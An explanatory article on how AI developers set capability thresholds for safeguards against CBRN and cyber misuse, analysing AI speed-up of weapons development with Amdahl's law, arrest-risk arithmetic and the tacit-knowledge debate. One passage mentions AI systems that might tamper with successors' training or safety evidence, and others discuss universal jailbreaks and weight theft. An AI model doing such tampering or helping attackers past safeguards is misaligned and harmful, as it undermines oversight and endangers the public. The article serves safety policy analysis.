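# AI speed-up of weapons development as a trigger for safeguards against misuse

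## Capability thresholds and help with building weapons

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have promised in writing to add safeguards once a model could significantly help malicious people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of these companies also include cyber weapons. Each promise sets a capability threshold in advance. This is the level of AI ability at which the company will assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards.

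A model could help such people succeed where they would otherwise fail, stand in for a specialist they cannot hire, or save them time. A threshold that concerns time is a threshold on speed-up, which is the time weaponisation takes without the model divided by the time it takes with the model. Weaponisation means the whole process from intending harm to having a usable weapon. Thresholds usually mention time alongside other factors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), a model crosses the critical line for biology when its help "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill attackers need. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

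### If a model can do X, then safeguards Y

Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, uses the term conditional, or if-then, commitment for a promise to adopt stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. Such commitments suit dangers that do not yet exist when a company writes the rule. In September 2023, when Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models did little more than chat. Strict safeguards would then have burdened users for no gain, but a company that waits for a dangerous model before building safeguards starts too late. An if-then commitment lets the company decide in advance which safeguards it will have to build, and by when.

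The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, allowed the company to release a model in two cases. In the first, the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold for the existing safeguards to be adequate. In the second, the model had passed the threshold, the stronger safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model needed no further safeguards. If a model needed the stronger safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

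When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards without having shown that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. The threshold is therefore distinct from the trigger, which is the rule for what evidence about a threshold activates safeguards. For Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to provide this help, and Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could not show that the model lacked that ability.

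### From one policy to a dozen

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September that year. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, to fill in later. The company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

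Anthropic hoped competitors would copy the policy, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, now has two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level must have safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level must have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later.

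METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. All twelve policies included safeguards against misuse of a model after release, but only nine had capability thresholds. METR found none in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, which in effect described safeguards without clearly stating what would trigger them. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

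Lawmakers have also adopted thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The passages that METR quotes from the two texts let developers choose where to set the thresholds.

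The policies kept changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them from 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or prove too cautious.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further, and Anthropic gave two main reasons for it that directly concern the thresholds. First, pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Second, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had sketched for the highest levels.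 Anthropic's table still lists capability thresholds, but it now puts what the company plans to do and what it recommends to the whole industry in separate columns, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

OpenAI was also revising its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, which meant that stronger safeguards were required. Late in the year, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared if-then standards for all developers. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, each developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

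### Four kinds of threshold

An if-then rule needs something to measure, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four candidates.

A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used to train a model. Developers can count this amount fairly easily and can know it before the model exists. But more processing power does not always mean more risk, and two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do in biology.

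A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on the danger itself. For example, a government might decide that no model may add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of an attack that kills a thousand people. Of the possible thresholds, this kind is the closest to what people care about. But the added risk is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people want to attempt such an attack, how many of them the police would stop, and how much the model improves the others' chances of success, and nobody can estimate these reliably.

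A developer using an outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert creating a biological weapon with an AI's help, and assesses how much the model would contribute to it. Meta's framework works this way. Its highest level is for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on the company's list. Such thresholds are clearly connected to real harm, but it is hard to write scenarios that are both comprehensive and realistic, and to test a model against them.

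A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, or can help a person do. Testers can check an ability more easily than the probability of harm, and abilities indicate danger better than processing power does. But an ability leads to harm only if somebody wants to use it that way and succeeds.

Capability thresholds became the usual choice for biology because they were the best available compromise. Catastrophic biological attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate the risk from past cases, and the amount of processing power doesn't show whether a model is useful to a biologist. Microsoft also cites flexibility as a reason, and describes its levels in words because understanding of these risks is still at an early stage.

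In practice, capability and outcome are not clearly separate. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks use slight variations on a single question, which is whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available. This consensus is largely among the firms that write the frameworks, though the Forum also consulted academics and officials.

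The Forum acknowledges that the question also has a limit, because a person with all the right information may still have no laboratory or materials. It therefore advises developers to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, and to consider it together with other thresholds.

### Uplift, baseline and novice

The Forum's question is about both the model and the people who use it. Answering it requires three terms that are used throughout the subject.

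Uplift is any improvement in what a person can achieve with a model over what they could achieve without it. Similarly, a friend's help over the phone gives uplift to someone assembling a flat-pack wardrobe if it lets them finish when they would otherwise have given up, or finish in two hours instead of four. The second case is speed-up, the part of uplift that concerns time.

The baseline is the set of tools and help that the comparison assumes a person already has. A model saves more time when compared with a weaker baseline, just as satellite navigation saves more time for a driver with no map than for one with a good road atlas. Developers have chosen different baselines: Anthropic's planning trials compared its models with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative, while OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry refers to the tools of 2021.

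A novice is a person with basic technical training but no specialist knowledge of the weapon concerned. Novices can follow a procedure and use standard equipment, but they do not know where work on that weapon goes wrong. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The average person has much less technical training, so a finding about novices does not apply to the general public.

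### The stages of weaponisation

Weaponisation has several stages, and a model may be useful at one and useless at the next. In abstract terms they are:

1. planning, in which the attacker settles on an aim and a means and works out the steps;
2. acquiring materials, including equipment and somewhere to work;
3. production of the harmful thing itself;
4. preparation for use, which turns the product into something an attacker can store, carry and use;
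5. delivery to the target.

Cyber weapons follow the outline only loosely, with code and access to computers in place of physical materials.

A bottleneck is a stage that limits how fast an attacker can complete the whole process, or whether they can complete it at all. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test a model against the known bottlenecks, from generating ideas through acquisition and formulation to release, and separately assess whether the model can carry out biological research by itself. It warns against interpreting any of these results in isolation.

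The location of the bottleneck also helps explain why companies with general-purpose models pay so much attention to biology. Every safety framework that METR had collected by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic says it prioritizes this risk because an attack with something contagious could spread far beyond its first target, and because supplies and equipment have become cheaper and more standard, which has weakened a barrier that used to protect people without any upkeep. If materials are getting easier to obtain, know-how makes up more of the remaining barrier, and language models offer know-how. Unlike a website, a good enough model can answer questions from someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. How much of the necessary skill a person can learn from text is disputed, since some of it is practical knack that experts struggle to put into words.

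### Misuse, undirected harm and theft

Help with weapons is a form of misuse, in which a person directs the model to do harm or assist with it. An AI system might also cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's table of thresholds has a separate row for that danger, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind systems inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence people use to judge their successors' safety.

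Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, traces misuse to a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He traces loss of control to how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A filter that blocks malicious customers does nothing about a model that misbehaves when no customer is involved. Faster weaponisation, as a trigger for safeguards, belongs with misuse because it assumes that a person is using the model to speed up a project.

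An attacker can misuse a model in two ways. The first is to use it through the developer's own service. The developer can guard against this by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking who gets access. The second is to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and access checks no longer apply. The policies therefore treat securing the weights as a duty separate from safeguards on use, and METR found this duty in eleven of the twelve.

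A developer need not guard equally against theft and jailbreaks at every capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic did not require its ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled and malicious employee. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a theft was less likely to give them that access than a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Theft matters more at higher levels, where the attacker may be a state, and adequate defences may not exist. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged security against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions to be "currently not possible".

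## What it means for AI to speed up weapons development

Speed-up is the time a project would take without a model divided by the time it takes with one. A project that would take 24 months without the model and takes 12 with it has a speed-up of 2. A speed-up of 1 means the model saves no time, and a speed-up below 1 means it slows the project, perhaps because the user wastes time following bad advice. The comparison is valid only if everything else stays the same. If someone finishes in half the time because they settled for a cruder weapon, the ratio is still 2, even though the model didn't save them that time.

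### Help that saves no time

A model can make an attack more likely or more harmful without speeding up weapons development. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as significantly dangerous if it lets more people achieve a harmful outcome, or if it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can achieve it. Suppose a project takes 24 months with or without a model, so the speed-up factor is 1. The model might still raise the weapon's chance of working from 10% to 30%, or let an undergraduate do what used to require a doctorate. It might also help the person produce ten times as much, make something deadlier or attract less attention.

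The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that AI tools can reduce the "expertise, time, cost, and iterations" that biological weapons require. A threshold based only on time would miss the other three, which is one reason to mention time alongside other factors. Anthropic's threshold for state programmes, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, gave three examples of substantial uplift: designing novel weapons, dramatically lowering technical barriers, and "substantially accelerating existing processes". Under that wording, a model could cross the threshold through speed alone.

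Users can also use a model's uplift to increase scale or quality instead of speed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people who get more computing power often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, an attacker with two years to spare might use a model to make more of a weapon, or to test it more thoroughly, and still take two years. Measuring only development time would then show no speed-up, even though the danger had grown.

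### Why the whole speeds up by less than its parts

A model seldom helps equally with every stage. Let p be the share of the original time that the model affects, and let s be the speed-up within that share. If the whole project takes time T, the affected part shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

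This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that extra processors don't speed up limits how much faster the whole program can run.

Suppose a hypothetical 24-month project consists of 6 months of planning, 8 of troubleshooting and 10 of physical work. A model makes planning four times as fast and troubleshooting twice as fast, but doesn't speed up the physical work. Planning now takes 1.5 months and troubleshooting 4, so the whole project takes 15.5 months. The overall speed-up is 24/15.5, or about 1.55, which is less than the speed-up of either stage the model helped with.

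The formula gives the same answer. The model affects 14 of the 24 months, so p is about 0.58. Those 14 months shrink to 5.5, so s is about 2.55. (Simply averaging 4 and 2 would give 3, which is too high.)

Physical work limits the speed-up that better models can provide. Even if planning and troubleshooting took no time, the 10 months of physical work would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 24/10, or 2.4. Physical work made up 42% of the original project but makes up 65% of the shortened one, so further improvements in planning matter less and less. Doubling the speed of planning again would save only about three weeks, while cutting the physical work by a tenth would save a month. Cyber attacks have few physical stages, so their maximum speed-up is much higher.

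The formula relies on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the stages happen one after another, without overlapping. If the attacker would have done the planning while waiting for a delivery, faster planning saves no time, because the delivery arrives no sooner.

The second assumption is that the physical work stays the same length, but a model could shorten it through advice alone. Suppose the 10 months consist of five rounds of two months each, because the early rounds fail. If better advice prevents two of the failures, the physical work takes 6 months, the project takes 11.5, and the speed-up rises to about 2.1. The word "iterations" in the Belfer Center's list matters because fewer rounds shorten a project even when each round takes as long as before.

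AI might also speed up the physical work directly, for example through laboratory robots. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reviews evidence that both mental and physical research tasks can go faster, in some studies by a factor of ten or more. But it also finds limits that are hard to remove, such as the maximum rate at which cells grow, so researchers would still have to wait for cultures to grow however capable the AI is.

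### From months saved to attacks completed

A faster project is more dangerous mainly because it leaves less time for something to stop it. Assume that the attacker in the example has a 5% chance each month of being stopped, whether by the police, an accident or a quarrel with an accomplice. The chance of getting through 24 months is then 29% (0.95^24), compared with 45% for 15.5 months. The model has raised the chance of finishing by about half without making the attacker more skilled.

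The added risk depends on the number of months saved, which the ratio alone does not show. For a project that would otherwise take only 6 months, the same speed-up of 1.55 saves about two months and raises the chance of finishing from 74% to 82%. A threshold based on a ratio therefore treats long and short projects alike, even though speeding up a long one adds more risk.

Real plots offer a rough check on the invented 5%. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) used court records and other public sources to study 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Twenty-eight ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempted one. For the 30 plots with approximate start dates, it estimated an average length of 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days. If arrests happen at a steady rate, these figures imply an arrest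 risk of roughly 9% a month. At that rate, the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of finishing, from 10% to 23%.

But this is only a rough check, because nearly all the plots in Kaplan's data involved conventional weapons, and he left out plots that ended on their own. A 24-month project would also have been among the longest in his data.

The assumption that the risk of arrest is steady over time is a bigger problem. Buying equipment and working with it probably attract more attention than reading at home. If the whole risk of arrest fell in the 10 months of physical work, a model that shortened only planning and troubleshooting would not change the chance of finishing. How much saving time changes the risk therefore depends on which months the model saves.

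Kaplan wanted to know how many plots are under way at any moment. This equals the number that start each year multiplied by their average length in years. If about three start each year and last 0.74 years on average, 2.3 are under way at a time. If an AI model shortened every plot by a factor of 1.55 and just as many people started one, about 1.5 would be under way at a time. Police who counted ongoing plots would therefore find fewer of them, even though the danger had increased.

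Concealment can matter as much as speed. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base, one of Kaplan's cases, a plotter explained his intentions to a man who was cooperating with the authorities. A person who can ask a model instead of an accomplice avoids that danger. If this lowered the monthly risk in the invented project from 5% to 3%, the chance of finishing would rise from 29% to 48% without any speed-up.

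A speed-up can also let attackers finish a project before they run out of patience or money. An attacker who gives up after 18 months would never finish a 24-month project, but would finish it if AI cut it to 15.5 months and nobody stopped it first. A small difference in the speed-up can decide whether this attacker finishes. A speed-up of 1.3 would not be enough, because the project would still take about 18.5 months, but a speed-up of 1.4 would cut it to about 17.

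### A state, a beginner and a defender

A state programme with its own laboratories might succeed with or without AI. Speed-up is easy to define in this case, by comparing how long the programme would take with AI and without it. The calculation about arrests does not apply, because the state controls the police. But getting a weapon sooner still does harm, because other countries have less time to notice the programme and respond.

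Outside pressure can also delay a state's weapons programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the examples of Iraq and the Soviet Union, where the threat of an inspection alone could lead a programme to halt work, move equipment or destroy part of its stock. A shorter programme would probably face fewer interruptions of this kind.

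But saving time may be the smallest benefit AI offers a capable state. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange worries that AI could help even a country like Russia build weapons worse than anything found in nature. Measuring speed would not capture that increase in harm. CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists and industry. CSIS adds that AI could also, in theory, make parts of a nuclear programme less visible.

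If a novice who would never have succeeded alone succeeds with the model in a year, the speed-up is infinite or undefined, because there is no unaided time to compare with that year. The useful number is then the change in the chance of success. Researchers who time people in laboratories face the same problem. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared average times up to a fixed cut-off, counting anyone who didn't finish as having taken the full time.

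Whether a speed-up enables a novice to build a weapon also depends on why the novice would otherwise have failed. Someone who would need five years to learn the work, but would lose interest after one, lacks only time, so a large enough speed-up solves the problem. Someone who can't get the materials would only reach that obstacle sooner. CSIS points out, for example, that a model may explain how to enrich uranium without supplying any centrifuges.

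Finally, the same model might help defenders just as much. Suppose investigators use it too, and their monthly chance of stopping the invented project rises from 5% to 7.6%. The attacker needs only 15.5 months but has the same 29% chance of finishing as when neither side used the model.

The speed-ups for attackers and defenders are unlikely to cancel out, because Amdahl's law applies to defenders as well. Suppose a vaccine takes 2 months to design and 10 to test and manufacture. A model that makes the design four times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 10.5, a speed-up of only 1.14, while an equally capable model gives the attacker a speed-up of 1.55. CSIS sees a similar risk in nuclear monitoring, where the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning but commercial AI may advance faster than international institutions can adapt. A speed-up threshold measures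 only the attacker's side, which makes it easier to test, but a model that crosses it has not necessarily made the world more dangerous overall.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

All of these calculations depend on how many months a model can affect, and experts disagree about this for laboratory work. The disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science relies on learned practices and unspoken standards as well as explicit methods.

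Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, where beginners learn by failing repeatedly under experienced supervision. She argues that instructions have been published for decades, so a model that finds them faster does not remove the main difficulty. Her example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists. Its members released what they believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop, but nobody was harmed.

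Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on a Soviet case in which a Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it work, so the designers had to come and work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Production took five years, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments. If those three years are part of the five, an AI model that fully replaced the visiting designers and saved all the other time would have sped up the transfer by a factor of at most 5/3 (about 1.7), unless it also reduced the number of experiments.

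Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can put the important ones into words. Their main historical case is the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training or teacher, but he completed a long and technically demanding project by learning from online sources. They say his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

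Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance from start to finish. In their June 2025 preprint, an earlier version of this work, they also said that existing tests do not account for how AI can help people who are already skilled.

Neither side's evidence fits the disputed case very well. The Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which a small group may not need to do, and it had no AI assistant available at all hours. Aum may have been unusually incompetent, as a reader with laboratory experience argued in a comment on Olvera's essay. The reader also thought ordinary coordination and first-year university knowledge were enough for most of the handling Olvera describes.

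The Norwegian bomber worked with chemicals, which do not die or become contaminated the way living material does. He is also just one person who succeeded, and people who tried and failed leave fewer records. The dialogues show that a model can describe a procedure correctly, but nobody in them had to carry it out.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenges the claim that AI can put tacit knowledge into words. A beginner cannot tell good advice from bad, and experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols. Even flawless instructions need adapting to local water, equipment and supplies, which takes further experiments. She also thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that haven't been written down yet. Experts cannot explain some of it because they don't know they have it, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team splits up.

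The disagreement is partly about definitions. Under the definition Brent and McKelvey favour, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, so any tip a model can supply no longer counts as tacit. The important question is how much of the difficulty of developing a weapon remains after a model has supplied such tips.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that physical skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette, may remain largely out of an AI assistant's reach. But an assistant could supply undocumented adjustments that people are able to describe, as well as what the paper calls communal knowledge, which comes from combining several fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal" for knowledge that a particular team creates by working together, and a model that has read every textbook would still lack that knowledge.

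The Norwegian case also suggests that tacit knowledge is better seen as a delay than as a wall. The bomber troubleshot his way past repeated problems, so he acquired the practical skill by himself, and it cost him time. The question for speed-up is whether a model shortens that learning. In the invented project, the answer makes a large difference:

| What the model helps with | Planning (months) | Troubleshooting (months) | Physical work (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up | Chance of finishing at 5% monthly risk |
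|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 1 | 29% |
| Planning only | 1.5 | 8 | 10 | 19.5 | 1.23 | 37% |
| Planning and troubleshooting | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 15.5 | 1.55 | 45% |
| Both, with two failed rounds avoided | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 11.5 | 2.09 | 55% |

A beginner would probably end up near the second row if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, or below the first if the model's mistakes also waste more time than its advice saves. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the third or fourth row is more likely.

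There is little direct evidence on whether AI speeds up weapons development. In 2024, Anthropic gave eight people some basic laboratory tasks and found no sign that its model helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, even those with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller bottleneck than many have suggested. If so, inexperience would be less of a barrier for beginners, but they would also have less to gain from a model. The trial had too few people and its tasks were too simple to settle much.

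The balance could also shift as laboratories automate. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expect general-purpose robots to eventually make practical skill easier to transfer. For now, she writes, automated systems serve particular projects, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new project.

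## Whose work is sped up, and compared with what

How much a model speeds up weapons development depends on who uses it and what their work is compared with. The same model might halve the time a chemistry graduate needs but save an experienced weapons scientist only a week. Both savings shrink if the baseline assumes that these people already use last year's chatbot. A company that sets a threshold for safeguards therefore has to specify an actor, a weapon, a baseline and a degree of help.

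### The wording at six companies

The table below compares six large developers' choices for chemical and biological weapons, or for all CBRN weapons where a company treats them together. The policy versions compared were not all issued at the same time. Anthropic's wording took effect on 8 July 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, succeeds its Frontier AI Framework. Meta presented it with a safety report on its Muse Spark model.

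OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it by August, but OpenAI used it again in September to classify Astra. METR quoted the Google DeepMind and Microsoft wording in December 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum quoted Amazon's in May 2025, so these three companies may have changed their wording since.

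| Threshold | Actor | Weapon | Baseline | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None in the wording | "significantly help" them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Novel chemical or biological weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist |
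| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Known chemical or biological threat | Tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create it |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Expert, or the model working without people | Highly dangerous novel threat (expert); regulated or novel biological threat (model alone) | None in the wording | "enable" the expert, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle |
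| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (December 2025, from METR) | Attacker with low to medium resources | CBRN, in reference scenarios | No generative AI | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon (May 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum) | Person who is not an expert in the subject | CBRN | Other publicly available research or tools | "material uplift", enough to produce and deploy the weapon reliably |
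| Microsoft, High (December 2025, from METR) | PhD-level expert, or person with a science education | Novel CBRN (expert); known CBRN (science education) | None in the wording | "meaningful uplift" |
| Microsoft, Critical (December 2025, from METR) | Expert, or low-skilled person | Highly dangerous novel threat (expert); known CBRN (low-skilled) | None in the wording | "meaningful uplift" (expert); "significantly lowers the barriers" (low-skilled) |
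| Meta, outcome 1 (version 2) | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Known medium-impact chemical or biological weapon | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | "substantially contribute" |
| Meta, outcome 2 (version 2) | Well-resourced, highly skilled group | High-impact weapon equivalent to known ones | Same | "substantially contribute" |
| Meta, outcome 3 (version 2) | Highly skilled group with extensive resources | High-impact biological weapon with novel capabilities | Same | "meaningfully accelerate" development |

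Only Meta's outcome 3 explicitly mentions speed. Elsewhere, saving time counts only if it amounts to significant, meaningful or material help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves how much help that is. Meta is more explicit about cyber attacks, where all three of its scenarios describe attacks that take significantly less money or time than they would without frontier AI.

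Meta's previous framework, which METR quotes, was less likely to count a speed-up because it used the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only saves attackers time cannot meet that test, because they would eventually have succeeded without it. In the new version, a model reaches the High level if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, which a large enough speed-up plausibly would. Meta has kept "uniquely enable" only as one of two ways for a model to reach the Critical level.

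The companies also classify people differently. Anthropic and OpenAI treat someone with an undergraduate science degree as roughly a novice, while Microsoft treats the same person as a medium-skilled actor and uses "low-skilled" for people who know less. Google DeepMind classifies people by resources instead of skill, so a professor working alone on a small budget could fall in the same class as a beginner.

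Even a single definition of "novice" can cover people of very different ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold for biology and chemistry leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose 100,000 people fit the definition. On the first reading, enabling ten unusually gifted ones would be enough to meet the threshold. Measures of speed-up have the same problem, because an average over all novices can hide very large gains for a few.

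### Beginners, experts and state programmes

Beginners matter because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 10 experts each attempt to build a weapon, and that without AI each beginner has a 0.1% chance of success and each expert 10% (invented figures). Each group can expect one success. A model that raises the beginners' chance to 0.5% adds four successes, while a model that doubles the experts' chance adds one. But if the experts are working on a novel weapon that would kill ten times as many people, their one extra success does more harm than the beginners' four.

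In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus among developers only on measuring uplift for low-skilled people, though several companies also had thresholds for experts. OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, roughly follow the difference between known and novel weapons. In the definitions METR quotes, High is for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical is for models that could open an unprecedented route.

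State programmes get less attention, although speed-up is easiest to define for them. Meta considers both state and non-state attackers when it writes its scenarios. Anthropic named state programmes in its upper threshold in 2025 but no longer does. It says its current wording focuses on the kinds of team that would be realistic for threat actors.

A deadline can make speed measurable for beginners, who might never finish without help. The Frontier Model Forum records that in May 2025 Anthropic assessed its lower threshold by what attackers with funding but no specialist knowledge could achieve within one year. The hypothetical 24-month project would need a speed-up of at least 2 to meet that deadline. With the speed-up of 1.55 from the earlier example, it would take 15.5 months and count as a failure.

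A deadline makes testing simpler, because testers need to know only who finishes in time. But the test misses any speed-up too small to meet the deadline. With a 12-month deadline, a model that cut the project from 24 months to 13 would get the same result as one that saved no time. A slightly better successor that met the deadline would then look like a sudden jump in capability.

### Past one line and short of another

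Suppose a model knows what a good graduate student knows and, as before, speeds up the beginner's 24-month project by a factor of 1.55. A team of experts needs 30 months to develop something novel, and spends only 2 of them on the kind of reading and planning the model does well. If the model makes that part four times as fast, the team saves 1.5 months, and the speed-up is 30/28.5, or about 1.05. A company that regarded 1.55 as significant would put this model past CB-1 or OpenAI's High level, but well short of CB-2 or Critical.

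A model may also help experts before it helps novices. If it occasionally makes serious mistakes, an expert who spots them may still find it useful, but it could be dangerous to a beginner who misses them. METR cites OpenAI's assessment that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats, which put the models at the medium level of OpenAI's earlier framework. OpenAI described a later system, deep research, as only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

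Meta lists different abilities as relevant to helping beginners with known weapons and helping experts with novel ones. For beginners, it looks at whether a model can summarise technical information in a way non-experts can follow. For experts, it looks at PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialities and at whether the model can use biological design software. A model could be excellent at explaining and poor with the software, or the reverse, so a company's upper threshold is not simply a higher level of the ability its lower threshold covers.

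Several thresholds do not cover an expert working on a known weapon. Microsoft's Medium level does, and Meta's outcome 2 largely does, but CB-1 and CB-2 do not, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels do so only if the model can do the whole job itself. If a model cut a trained biologist's work on a known weapon from 12 months to 6, that alone would not put it past any of these last four thresholds. A model this helpful would probably help beginners too, and so cross the lower thresholds. But a pure speed-up is most likely when the user is an expert working on a known weapon, since the expert could have finished without AI.

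OpenAI has separate High and Critical thresholds for cyber capability, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. According to OpenAI's announcement of Astra, a Critical model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two thresholds differ mainly in autonomy, so a model that still needs an expert at every step could make that expert many times faster and remain at High.

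### Anthropic's upper threshold

Anthropic added its upper threshold for CBRN weapons in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025. The threshold covered uplift to a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts, and one of the three examples of such uplift was "substantially accelerating existing processes".

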